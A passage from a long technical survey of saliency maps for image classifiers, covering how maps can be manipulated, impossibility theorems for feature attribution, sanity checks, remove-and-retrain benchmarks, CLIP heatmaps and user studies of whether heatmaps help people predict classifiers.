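because the sum is exactly what backpropagation computes. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero also reduces to gradient times input if a ReLU network has no biases. Scaling the photograph then scales the score by the same factor, so the gradient stays constant along the path. Two methods with different justifications can thus produce the same map, and their agreement is no independent confirmation.

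Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, found a simple way to change such maps. They added a constant vector $m$ to every input and adjusted the biases in the first layer to cancel it:

$$w^T(x + m) + (b - w^T m) = w^T x + b$$

The later layers receive the same numbers as before, so the labels and gradients don't change. For example, a single neuron with a weight of 2, a bias of 0 and an input of 0.5 has an output of 1. Shifting the input by −1 makes it −0.5, and changing the bias to 2 keeps the output at 1. Gradient times input, however, falls from 1 to −1.

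On images of handwritten digits, shifting every pixel by −1 left the maps of the plain gradient and guided backpropagation unchanged, but it altered those of gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gave the same maps as before, because black moved from 0 to −1 along with the images. Shifts that varied from pixel to pixel changed its maps too. With a chosen shift, Kindermans and colleagues made a drawing of a cat appear in the explanation of a digit.

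For integrated gradients, though, the changed map is correct for a different comparison. When pixel values run from −1 to 0, a baseline of zero is a white image, so the map compares the digit with white instead of black. If the user shifts the baseline by the same $m$ as the images, the map stays exactly the same. The construction is therefore strong evidence against choosing a baseline by its numerical value without checking what it looks like, but weaker evidence against the method itself. Kindermans and colleagues note that suitable normalisation would have undone their shifts, but they had no general rule for choosing a baseline.

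The plain gradient has its own weakness. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function $g$ of the input to every class score. The factor $\exp g$ then appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax and cancels:

$$\frac{\exp(S_c + g)}{\sum_k \exp(S_k + g)} = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}, \qquad \nabla(S_c + g) = \nabla S_c + \nabla g$$

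Adding the same function $g$ of the image to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged but adds $\nabla g$ to the gradient of each score. For example, if the scores for "train", "tram" and "bus" all increase by ten times the brightness of the top left pixel, the probability of "train" stays the same, but that pixel has a large gradient in all three maps. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrated the effect with Grad-CAM on a photograph of a football. After the network was altered, the highlighted area moved to the upper left corner in the map computed from class scores, while the map computed from probabilities didn't change.

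The altered map is faithful to the class score, but the score alone doesn't determine the label. Probabilities avoid this problem but bring back the influence of rival classes, which is why Simonyan and colleagues used scores. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) finds that the two choices can lead to radically different conclusions. The added function $g$ cancels in the difference $S_A - S_B$, so it doesn't affect a contrastive map. The construction also doesn't work on networks without a softmax, like the one that recognised trains by their rails, because raising every score would change which objects the network detects.

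The proof shows that a misleading network can exist, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces one. Srinivas and Fleuret ask why gradient maps usually look sensible if they could look like anything. They suggest that a class score partly measures how typical a photograph is of its class, so its gradient shows what would make the photograph more typical. To test this, they trained some networks to model the distribution of images better and others to model it worse. The better models had clearer gradient maps. More surprisingly, these maps picked out the pixels that didn't matter to an ordinary network more accurately than that network's own gradients did. A clear gradient map may therefore reveal more about how the class looks than about how the network tells it from other classes. The researchers advise against using gradients of class scores to interpret a classifier.

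### Same map, different behaviour

A map can also stay the same while the network's behaviour changes. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for the methods with the best theoretical credentials. Their theorem, which appeared in the journal *PNAS* in 2024, covers every attribution method that has two properties:

- A method is complete if, as with integrated gradients, the relevances add up to the change in output from the baseline (or from the average output, if there are several baselines).
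- A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of single pixels, each pixel gets the relevance it would get from its own function alone.

Integrated gradients has both properties. So does SHAP, a version of the rival method from economics that averages over all orders.

For a model with a single pixel, completeness already determines the answer. The relevance must be $f(x) - f(x')$, whatever the method. Take a baseline of 0, a pixel value of 1 and two models:

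$$f(t) = t, \qquad g(t) = 3t - 2t^2$$

Both outputs rise from 0 to 1, so both models give the pixel a relevance of 1. But the slope at 1 is +1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$. If the pixel brightens to 1.1, $f$ rises to 1.1 and $g$ falls to 0.88. A user who sees only the relevance can't tell whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the score. A relevance of zero can mislead in the same way. The model $h(t) = 4t - 4t^2$ is 0 at both ends, so the pixel gets no relevance, yet $h$ has a slope of −4 at 1.

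The theorem extends this to a user who may turn the relevance into an answer by any rule, including one that tosses a coin. The user wants to tell two behaviours apart within a small window around the pixel's current value, such as a rising score and a falling one. Specificity is the chance of a correct answer when the score rises, for the least favourable model that behaves this way. Sensitivity is the same for a falling score. For every complete and linear method,

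$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "rises" achieves 1 + 0. No rule based on the relevance can guarantee more.

The result assumes that the baseline lies outside the window, or that at least some baselines do if there are several. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes models that show either behaviour inside the window and follow straight lines outside it. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this second condition, since they can reproduce any function made of straight pieces.

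The proof changes the model outside the window of pixel values the user is examining. In one example, the window runs from 0.8 to 1.2, with the pixel at 1 and the baseline at 0. A falling model with a relevance of 1 can output $2 - t$ inside the window, where $t$ is the pixel's value. This gives 1 at the pixel's actual value and 1.2 at the left edge. From that edge, the output follows a straight line down to 0 at the baseline. For a relevance of 5, the line goes down to −4 instead. A rising model can be given any relevance in the same way. In an image with many pixels, the constructed model can depend on only one of them, and linearity reduces the problem to this case. A rising and a falling model can therefore have the same relevance, and any rule based on relevance must treat them alike.

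The theorem shows that models with the same map can differ in exactly the respect the user asked about. This is a stronger result than the general fact that any summary of a complicated model gives some different models the same value. The plain gradient does better on very local questions. If the window is small enough, it can perfectly separate models that respond noticeably to a pixel from models that hardly respond, while complete and linear methods still can't guarantee better results than guessing. This reverses the usual ranking, in which integrated gradients improves on the gradient by also accounting for the model's behavior farther from the input. A method that takes the baseline into account is also affected by how the model behaves there.

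Still, the guarantee concerns the worst case, and training may never produce the models in the proof. In reply, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, in a simple family of curves with a random coefficient, the relevance has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the curves, given a suitable baseline. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, three of them collections of small images. They tested whether attribution methods could identify whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. On the images, integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as random guessing, but so did the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME. These tests treated each pixel as a separate feature, whereas people read heatmaps by region, so the results don't establish that a red streak along the rails is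 equally uninformative.

A later paper, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), argues that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. If two features carry nearly the same information, equally good models may rely on different ones, and one fixed ranking can't be right for all of those models. This would matter to someone who trains a network several times and expects the same explanation each time, but it is less of a problem for a heatmap meant to explain only one trained network.

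### The defence from axioms

The impossibility theorem doesn't remove the properties for which Sundararajan and colleagues chose integrated gradients. The method gives relevance to a pixel on the flat part of a curve, which the plain gradient misses. It also always gives identical maps to networks with identical outputs. Adding the same function to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so it doesn't change a map computed from them.

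However, Bilodeau and colleagues note that the original completeness claim is false in general and that a valid version requires, for example, a gradient at almost every point of the path. The function that returns the smaller of two inputs fails this condition when both inputs rise together from 0 to 1, because it has no gradient where the inputs are equal.

The more important reply is that the theorem concerns only particular questions. In the example with $f$ and $g$, a relevance of 1 correctly gives the change in output between the baseline and the image, which is a different quantity from the slope at the image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) generalises this reply and traces each failure to a method "asked a question it was not designed to answer". It recommends that researchers report choices such as the baseline before anyone interprets a map. The theorem's assumptions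 also support this reply, since they exclude the question of what happens if the pixel changes to its baseline value. A complete and linear method answers that question exactly when the model is a sum of single-pixel functions.

This reply defends the mathematics better than it defends how people use the maps. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values (the quantities SHAP computes) near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. The function $h$ shows why this doesn't follow in general. Someone deciding whether to trust a classifier is also likely to ask what it would do if the photograph were slightly different, and a complete and linear method can't be relied on to answer that question.

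A user with a specific question can test the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that repeated queries can detect a spurious feature as reliably as the user wants, provided there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. The user varies the suspect pixels at random within the window and checks whether the output changes. For a watermark of ten pixels, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90 per cent of the models that respond to it, without any false alarms, if the output can't change faster than the pixels do. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so nobody could test a whole 50,000-pixel photograph this way. A heatmap can narrow the search, as it did with the horse detector's copyright tag.

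## Computational tests on trained networks

The proofs concern random networks, limiting cases or models built to make a method fail, so researchers have to run experiments to find out how heatmaps behave on the networks people use. They can do this without human participants, but they need a way to judge a map without knowing what the correct one looks like.

### Scrambling the weights and the labels

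Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, start from a modest requirement. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a map that explains the network should change if someone replaces the weights with random numbers. If the map stays the same, it can't help anyone find a fault in what the network learned. Their first test works as follows:

1. Compute the map for a photograph with the trained network.
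2. Replace the weights of the top layer, which produces the class scores, with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Move down the network, scrambling one more block of layers each time, until no trained weights remain.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

Scrambling all the layers of Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet, took 17 steps. Adebayo and colleagues also tested small networks trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing. In another version of the test, they scrambled one layer at a time, left the others intact, and got similar results.

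In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled "7", and trained a network until its answers matched the shuffled labels for more than 95 per cent of the training images. The network could only do this by memorising the labels, and on new images it did no better than guessing. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They argue that if a map of a CT scan looks the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map cannot explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

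The tests measured the similarity of two maps in several ways. Rank correlation compares the order of the pixels by relevance and gives 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. The tests used it both with and without the signs of the relevance values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the average value, contrast and pattern of matching patches in the two maps. Another measure compares the directions of the edges in the maps.

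The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, since their maps changed when the weights were randomized. The maps of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed the same no matter how much of the network was randomized. This fits the proof that, in a random network, guided backpropagation approximately copies the photograph. Training on shuffled labels changed the guided backpropagation maps somewhat, but they still gave positive relevance to most of the digit.

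Even when several blocks of the network had random weights, a viewer could still make out the bird in the integrated gradients and gradient times input maps of a bird photograph. Rank correlation with the original maps stayed high when signs were ignored, but with signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. This happened because both methods multiply gradients by pixel values (for integrated gradients, when the baseline is black). For example, if four pixels have brightness 0, 0, 9 and 9, and the trained network's gradients are 0.3, −0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, gradient times input gives 0, 0, 3.6 and 1.8. Random gradients of −0.2, 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1 give 0, 0, −2.7 and 0.9. The background stays blank and the object stays visible, although one of its pixels now counts against the class.

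Whether integrated gradients fails the randomization test depends on how the software displays its maps. According to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), Sundararajan and Taly replied that the method passes if the test keeps the signs of the map's values. This is a fair defence of the numbers, but Smilkov and colleagues had found that maps of ordinary photographs look clearer without signs, so users may well see the version that fails.

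### The edge detector

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no classifier or training data, yet its output looked strikingly like some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. The edge images could even seem to highlight the parts of an object that a person would expect to matter, so a viewer who expects an explanation may mistake them for one.

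A small calculation shows how edges can get into a map without any learning. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network with one filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. Here is a one-dimensional version, in which the filter has three arbitrary weights, 1, −2 and 1.5, and slides along a row of pixels:

$$S = \sum_i \max(0,\; x_{i-1} - 2x_i + 1.5\,x_{i+1})$$

In regions of uniform brightness, dark or bright, the filter's response is positive and the gradient for each pixel is the sum of the three weights, 0.5. If the brightness jumps from 1 to 4, the response at the first bright pixel is 1 − 8 + 6 = −1, so the ReLU blocks it. The gradients of the last dark pixel and the first two bright ones become −0.5, 2.5 and −1, while the others stay at 0.5. The map marks the edge, although nobody trained the filter to find edges and there is no class to explain.

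Adebayo and colleagues concluded that a viewer can't tell by looking at a map whether it depends on the model. They called their tests sanity checks, to be run before using a method, and said they hoped the paper would lead to more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". Many readers still treated it as a verdict, and Binder and colleagues complained that people often regard the randomisation test as the sole criterion for choosing or discarding a method.

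### Disputes over the sanity checks

One objection is that maps from trained and untrained networks may agree because of the task, which wouldn't count against the saliency method. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a standard picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a correct map for the trained network highlights it. Even an untrained convolutional network responds to structure in the image, so its map may highlight the digit too. Yona and Greenfeld suspect a similar effect with ImageNet, where many photographs show one centred object.

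They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on parts of an image that a random one would not. In one, they pasted two small ImageNet photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label always came from the first of two groups of classes, so the network had to identify the espresso and ignore the baboon. The maps from the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both concentrated on the espresso. With a random network, or one that hadn't been trained on this task, the maps covered both halves. In another task, the images contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the added shape, each with 99 per cent accuracy, and both methods highlighted the object that the network had been trained to name.

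So guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned. This is compatible with the earlier finding that its maps are partial copies of the photograph, since a network trained to ignore baboons may filter the baboon out of the copy. But the evidence consists mostly of example maps, and it doesn't show that guided backpropagation can distinguish two classes within the same network. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the check may be too weak to choose between methods, because both methods pass it once the task is suitable, but they don't conclude that guided backpropagation is good.

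Binder and colleagues criticise the measurement used in the randomisation test. They ran an occlusion test on the first 1,000 ImageNet validation images, replacing the regions that each map ranked highest with patches from a blurred copy and recording how far the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did clearly better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The randomisation test had ranked guided backpropagation below these three methods.

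Part of the explanation lies in the similarity index. For two patches $A$ and $B$ with equal means, SSIM reduces to

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances, $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance and $C$ is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and $C$ is negligible. Two maps with a covariance of 0.8 score 0.8, which counts as too similar. Two maps of pure random noise have a covariance of about 0 and score about 0, the best possible result, although neither contains any information about any network. Gradient maps are noisy in deep networks, so they get some of their good score from the noise. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can't separate the effect of scrambling the network from the amount of noise in the method.

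The scrambling is also less thorough than it looks. When only the top layers are random, the lower layers work as before. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after the scrambling. Strong signals also tend to survive. If one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, and random weights give the strong group a positive total, the weak group's total will exceed it in only about 3 per cent of cases. In networks with skip connections, which carry a copy of the signal past a layer, scrambling that layer can leave even the class scores similar, in which case a map that changed completely would be wrong.

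Several of these researchers developed LRP, which does badly in the randomisation test. They acknowledge that their alternative, occlusion, produces implausible images and that its results depend on how the tester alters the pixels. They still accept the principle behind the sanity checks, but they recommend using them only to fail maps that scrambling doesn't change at all, not to rank the methods that pass. That is also a sensible reading of the original result.

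A method can also pass the sanity checks for an uninteresting reason. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, noticed that when a network is given a handwritten 3, the 3 is visible in the maps for "7" and "5" as well. They made the labels compete for each pixel. A pixel with positive relevance stays in the map for the chosen label only if no other label gives it more, and negative relevances compete in the same way. With random weights and $k$ labels, each label has about a $1/k$ chance of keeping a given pixel. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the map is almost blank, so it differs greatly from the trained network's map and the method passes.

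Competition removes pixels that favour every class alike, but it can also remove real evidence. If a wheel adds 3 to the score for "car" and 4 to the score for "truck", it disappears from the map for "car", even if "car" has the higher total score because of the car's other parts. The rule itself makes the map nearly blank for a random network, so passing the test provides little information about the map for a trained one.

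### Removing pixels and putting them back

Other tests leave the network alone and change the photograph. The deletion score removes the regions of a photograph in order of relevance, highest first, and averages the probability of the class over all steps. The insertion score begins with an empty or blurred image and adds the regions back in the same order. With $n$ regions,

$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n} P_c(I_{-k}), \qquad \text{insertion} = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n} P_c(I_{+k})$$

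where $I_{-k}$ lacks the top $k$ regions and $I_{+k}$ contains only those. A good map should have a low deletion score, because the probability falls early, and a high insertion score, because it rises early. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, describe these two as the most popular measures of fidelity.

They can disagree about which map is better. Take the network that gives "train" a probability of 0.9 if it sees a locomotive or rails and 0.1 if it sees neither, and a photograph with four regions:

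| Order of relevance in the map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Sky, locomotive, rails, grass | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Locomotive, sky, grass, rails | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The first map does better on deletion because three steps remove both cues, while the second does better on insertion because its top region is enough to produce the label. The two tests can also disagree about real methods. In an example from *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024), deletion ranks one variant of integrated gradients first and insertion ranks another first.

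Both scores also depend on what replaces the missing pixels. Painting black over a black ball removes almost nothing, so a map that correctly ranks the ball first would get a poor deletion score. Grey or blurred patches would give a different score.

The more serious objection, which Sundararajan and colleagues had raised about occlusion, is that the probability may drop only because the network never saw such images in training. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 network fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent. But when they trained a new network of the same type on photographs altered in the same way, it reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information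 needed for the labels was evidently still there, and the first network had failed largely because the altered photographs were unlike those it was trained on.

### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues built their benchmark around this result. ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", works as follows:

1. Compute a map for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of pixels with the average colour.
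3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training set and measure its accuracy on the altered test set.
4. Compare the result with what happens when the pixels to remove are chosen at random, or by an edge detector.

The better a map ranks the inputs, the more accuracy should drop when the inputs it ranks highest are removed. Hooker and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information. They used the worst possible ranking, which removed the uninformative inputs first. Accuracy still fell quickly when the model was not retrained, which made the ranking look good. When the model was retrained, accuracy held steady until 75 per cent of the inputs were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

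The full benchmark covered 18 ways of ranking pixels on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs, with five training runs for each setting. The plain gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than random removal. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a single map, despite needing many more computations. Two related methods did far better than chance: one squares the relevance from each noisy copy of the image before averaging, and the other, VarGrad, takes the variance across the copies. Cancellation may explain part of the difference. If a pixel's gradient is 3 in one copy and −3 in another, the average is 0 and the pixel seems irrelevant, but the average of the squares is 9.

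ROAR evaluates a heatmap of one network through the accuracy of another, trained after the highlighted pixels are removed, so its results don't establish that most heatmaps describe the original network no better than random ones. Suppose a network recognises trains by their rails and a faithful map highlights the rails. Once they are removed, the new network can learn to recognise locomotives instead, and its accuracy may hardly change. The faithful map then gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues recognise that redundant cues may delay the drop in accuracy, and they remove pixels at several levels partly to catch it. They argue that when accuracy does drop, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. This is plausible, but they are still inferring what the network used from what the data contain.

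The shape of the removed area matters as well. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and found that Grad-CAM and the paper's own methods did significantly better than the others, while integrated gradients did poorly. Grad-CAM's maps consist of smooth blobs, and Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, give a reason to suspect that this helps. They removed the same share of each bird photograph either as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle:

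| Share removed | Accuracy after removing random pixels | Accuracy after removing a random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neither choosing scattered pixels nor choosing a rectangle uses any information about the network, yet the rectangle looks like a far better explanation by ROAR's standard. A network can fill in scattered gaps from the neighbouring pixels, but a missing block may remove a bird's head.

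Song and colleagues then blurred existing maps before running the benchmark. Blurring uses neither the photograph nor the network, so it cannot add information about how the network works. But it lowered the retrained accuracy, and so improved the ROAR score, in 76 of 81 comparisons. On ROAD, a variant designed to reduce such distortions, blurring improved the score in 78 of 81. The exception was Grad-CAM, for which the results were inconclusive.

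They also constructed a case with two pixels in which the label always equals the first pixel. An accurate explainer identifies the pixel that a given model relies on, which is sometimes the second. A useless explainer always picks the first, whatever the model does. The useless explainer gets the better ROAR score because the pixel removed is always the one that determines the label. A good score can therefore reflect knowledge of the data instead of the network, a weakness the pointing game also had.

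### Tiny changes to the photograph

A user might also expect two photographs that look the same and get the same label to have similar maps. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017), which Adebayo and colleagues cite, showed that an attacker can alter the map by making very small changes to the photograph, without changing the network or the label.

A one-pixel function shows how this can happen:

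$$f(x) = x + 0.01 \sin(200x)$$

The function $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(200x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.01, so its graph looks almost straight. But its slope is $1 + 2\cos(200x)$, which is 3 at $x = 0$ and −1 at $x \approx 0.016$. A change in brightness too small to see therefore reverses the sign of the relevance but barely affects the output. If a deep network's score has many such ripples, an attacker can look for small changes that push the gradients of many pixels in a chosen direction.

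In this example the plain gradient is correct at both points, because the slopes differ. Fragility alone therefore doesn't prove that a map is unfaithful. SmoothGrad with a noise level of 0.05 would give a slope of 1 at both points, which is steadier and arguably more useful, but it describes the photograph's neighbourhood rather than the photograph itself. In practice, a user can't see which ripple her photograph is on. If an invisible change would have moved the relevance from the locomotive to the sky, she has learned little from the map about how the network will classify the next train.

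### Planting the answer

All these tests are limited because nobody knows the correct map, so some researchers build datasets in which they do know it. Yona and Greenfeld's pairs of photographs are one example. Yang and Kim (2019) pasted objects into scenes so that one network could learn to name the object and another to name the scene from the same pictures. The pasted object should matter much less to the second network than to the first. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) altered both images and labels so that a network could reach high accuracy only by using the alteration.

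Planting a mark that alone determines the label avoids the main defect of scoring maps against boxes drawn by annotators. If the network predicts the label accurately on new images, it must be using the mark, so a map that puts most of its relevance elsewhere is wrong or at least misleading.

We can be certain which feature a network uses only to the extent that its classifications are accurate. Yona and Greenfeld's network for pairs of photographs was right about 77 per cent of the time, so it may not have been using the espresso on some images. A planted mark is also usually compact and easy to outline, unlike a sepia tone or a combination of cues. A method that finds a small mark has passed a real test of faithfulness for faults of that kind, such as the horse detector's copyright tag, but it could still miss a fault spread over the whole image.

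### Conflicting verdicts

Put side by side, the main tests don't agree on which of the early methods is best:

| Method | Random weights (Adebayo and colleagues) | ROAR (Hooker and colleagues) | Occlusion with blurred patches (Binder and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Passes | No better than random | Worse than guided backpropagation |
| Guided backpropagation | Fails | No better than random | Better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients |
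| Integrated gradients | Object stays visible, signs change | No better than random | Worse than guided backpropagation |

Some of the disagreement is harmless because the tests measure different things. The first checks whether a map depends on the network's weights at all, the second whether its highest-ranked pixels carry information that no other pixels can replace, and the third whether covering those pixels changes this network's output. A method can therefore do well on one test and badly on another. But averaging the three results doesn't show which map to believe.

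By the mid-2020s, researchers were also criticizing the metrics used to evaluate saliency maps. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) observe that these metrics, like the saliency methods themselves, are often based on intuition and may be unreliable for the same reason. They propose checking the metrics with ideas from psychometrics, the study of whether psychological tests measure what they should and give consistent results. In *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025) conclude from experiments across methods and metrics that existing evaluations don't allow a fair or meaningful comparison, because each relies on unstated assumptions. They also find that the maps contain too little information to explain a network's accuracy, the relationship between its classes or the effect of changes to the image.

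The first of these conclusions fits the record of deletion, insertion and ROAR well. But if the metrics are unreliable, both good and bad scores are weak evidence about a method. The best-supported failures are those that can be seen without fine measurement, such as a guided backpropagation map that still shows the same bird after every weight in the network has been randomized.

### Maps for objects that aren't there

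Heatmaps have the same difficulties in newer models. A vision-language model such as CLIP has no fixed list of classes. It turns a photograph and a text prompt into two lists of numbers of the same length, and the score is high if the lists, as vectors, point in a similar direction. Researchers adapted Grad-CAM and other methods to show which parts of the photograph match the prompt.

Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, find that these maps often highlight a prominent object even when the prompt names something else. Given a photograph of a horse and a dog and the prompt "sheep", the map lights up on the animals. They trace this to the text prompts. If $a_A$ and $a_B$ are the lists for two prompts, both scaled to length 1, and $\theta$ is the angle between them, then

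$$a_B = \cos\theta \; a_A + a_{B \perp A}$$

where the last term is the part of $a_B$ that has nothing in common with $a_A$. If the map depends linearly on the text, which holds exactly or approximately for many methods, the map for $B$ contains $\cos\theta$ times the map for $A$. Bilgiç and colleagues computed $\cos\theta$ for all 499,500 pairs of ImageNet class names. It was never zero, and the average was 0.59. So a map for an absent object would typically include more than half of the map for the object that is present, unless the remaining term cancels it. Software that scales each map to its own brightest point would hide even that reduction.

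One test compared saliency maps with outlines of the objects in 4,276 ImageNet photographs, scoring the overlap from 0 to 100. Grad-CAM on CLIP scored 44.7 when the prompt named an object in the picture and 33.8 when it named something absent. Another method on a similar model, SigLIP, scored 37.7 and 36.7, so its maps hardly depended on whether the named object was present.

The proposed remedy subtracts from the prompt whatever it shares with a list of related concepts, then computes the map from what is left. Averaged over all methods and models, with the main list, the map's overlap with the object in the picture rose from 48.2 to 51.6 when the prompt named that object, and stayed at about 40 when it named an absent one. The remedy therefore widened the gap by improving the maps for objects that were present.

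Those false maps, although called "hallucinations", may still be faithful to the model. If the embeddings of "dog" and "cat" point in similar directions, the dog's pixels in a photograph raise the score for "cat". A map that highlights the dog may therefore explain the "cat" score accurately, just as a husky's face can supply the whole score for "flute". The corrected map explains a different score, for a prompt that the user didn't enter. It may be easier to read, but it isn't necessarily more faithful to the original model.

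Bilgiç and colleagues also showed maps to 200 people and asked which class the model was focusing on. With the correction, participants answered more accurately, felt more confident and trusted the explanations more. However, naming the object a map depicts is easier than predicting what the model will do next or noticing that its answer is wrong. Most tests on trained networks don't involve human participants. Tests that randomize weights, delete pixels or plant marks can show at most that a map reflects the network, and even a perfectly faithful map might not help anyone.

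## Can people predict a classifier, or find its faults, from its heatmaps?

Forward simulation tests whether people understand a classifier by asking them to predict what it will do with a new photograph. It is a stricter test than a questionnaire, because liking the maps doesn't help anyone predict correctly. However, a map of the test photograph could give away the classifier's answer without explaining it, like the highlighted punctuation in Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system. The more careful studies therefore show people maps for a set of examples and then test them on new photographs without maps. Other experimenters give people a faulty classifier and check whether they notice the fault.

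### Cats and horses

Alqaraawi and colleagues asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar training images and the network's output for them. The network had correctly detected the animal in six of these images, missed it in three, and detected an animal that wasn't there in the other three. Half of the participants also saw an LRP map beside each example. Independently of this, half saw a bar chart of the network's ten highest class scores. Nobody saw maps of the 14 test photographs. Each correct prediction earned a bonus of 50 pence.

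Participants who saw the maps predicted 60.7 per cent of the outcomes correctly, against 55.1 per cent for those who didn't (p = 0.045). The difference is less than one photograph in 14, and the p-value is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The class scores made no significant difference to accuracy, and neither the maps nor the scores changed how confident people felt.

Alqaraawi and colleagues chose the 14 photographs so that the network was right about only six, but participants expected it to be right 67.3 per cent of the time. They predicted its output correctly for 79.4 per cent of the animals it found, 46.9 per cent of its false alarms and 36.7 per cent of its misses. The paper's conclusion gives higher figures for false alarms and misses, 49.2 and 43.8 per cent, apparently because these describe only the participants with maps. If so, nearly all of the maps' benefit came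 from photographs that the network got wrong, which would be useful because users most need to know when a classifier will fail. But even with maps, participants did no better than chance on these photographs, and Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that their design doesn't support firm conclusions about each type of outcome.

The network reported a horse in ten of the 14 photographs, correctly in six and wrongly in four. Someone who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71 per cent, better than either group. Participants couldn't have known this, but many probably went wrong by assuming that the network wouldn't report a horse in a photograph without one.

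The maps had a clearer effect on what people noticed. When participants listed the features they thought the network was sensitive to, 83.9 per cent of those named by people with maps were things a map can highlight, such as legs, a tail or an outline. Without maps, the share was 54.6 per cent, and people mentioned the background and colour more often. Knowing that legs matter isn't enough to predict the network's output for the next photograph, where the horse may stand at a different angle, and a map doesn't show how far the score would fall if the legs were hidden. The maps may also have drawn attention away from contrast and lighting, which can affect the score but have no particular location. Maps of missed animals were of little use, because they highlighted almost nothing and couldn't show what the network had failed to find.

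### Guessing the network's mistake

In Shen and Huang's *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020), heatmaps made people worse at guessing which wrong label a network had given a photograph. Online workers saw a misclassified photograph and its correct label, and had to pick the network's label from five options. The other four options came at random from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. One group also saw five heatmaps of the photograph, one from Grad-CAM, one from SmoothGrad and three from a method that searches for a small part of the image that is enough to keep the network's output stable.

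In the first experiment, workers picked the right option 73 per cent of the time with maps and 81 per cent without them. The two conditions used different photographs, and most workers had taken part in both. Shen and Huang therefore ran a second experiment, in which two separate groups judged the same 200 new photographs. Accuracy was again lower with maps, at 63 per cent compared with 73. Both differences were statistically significant.

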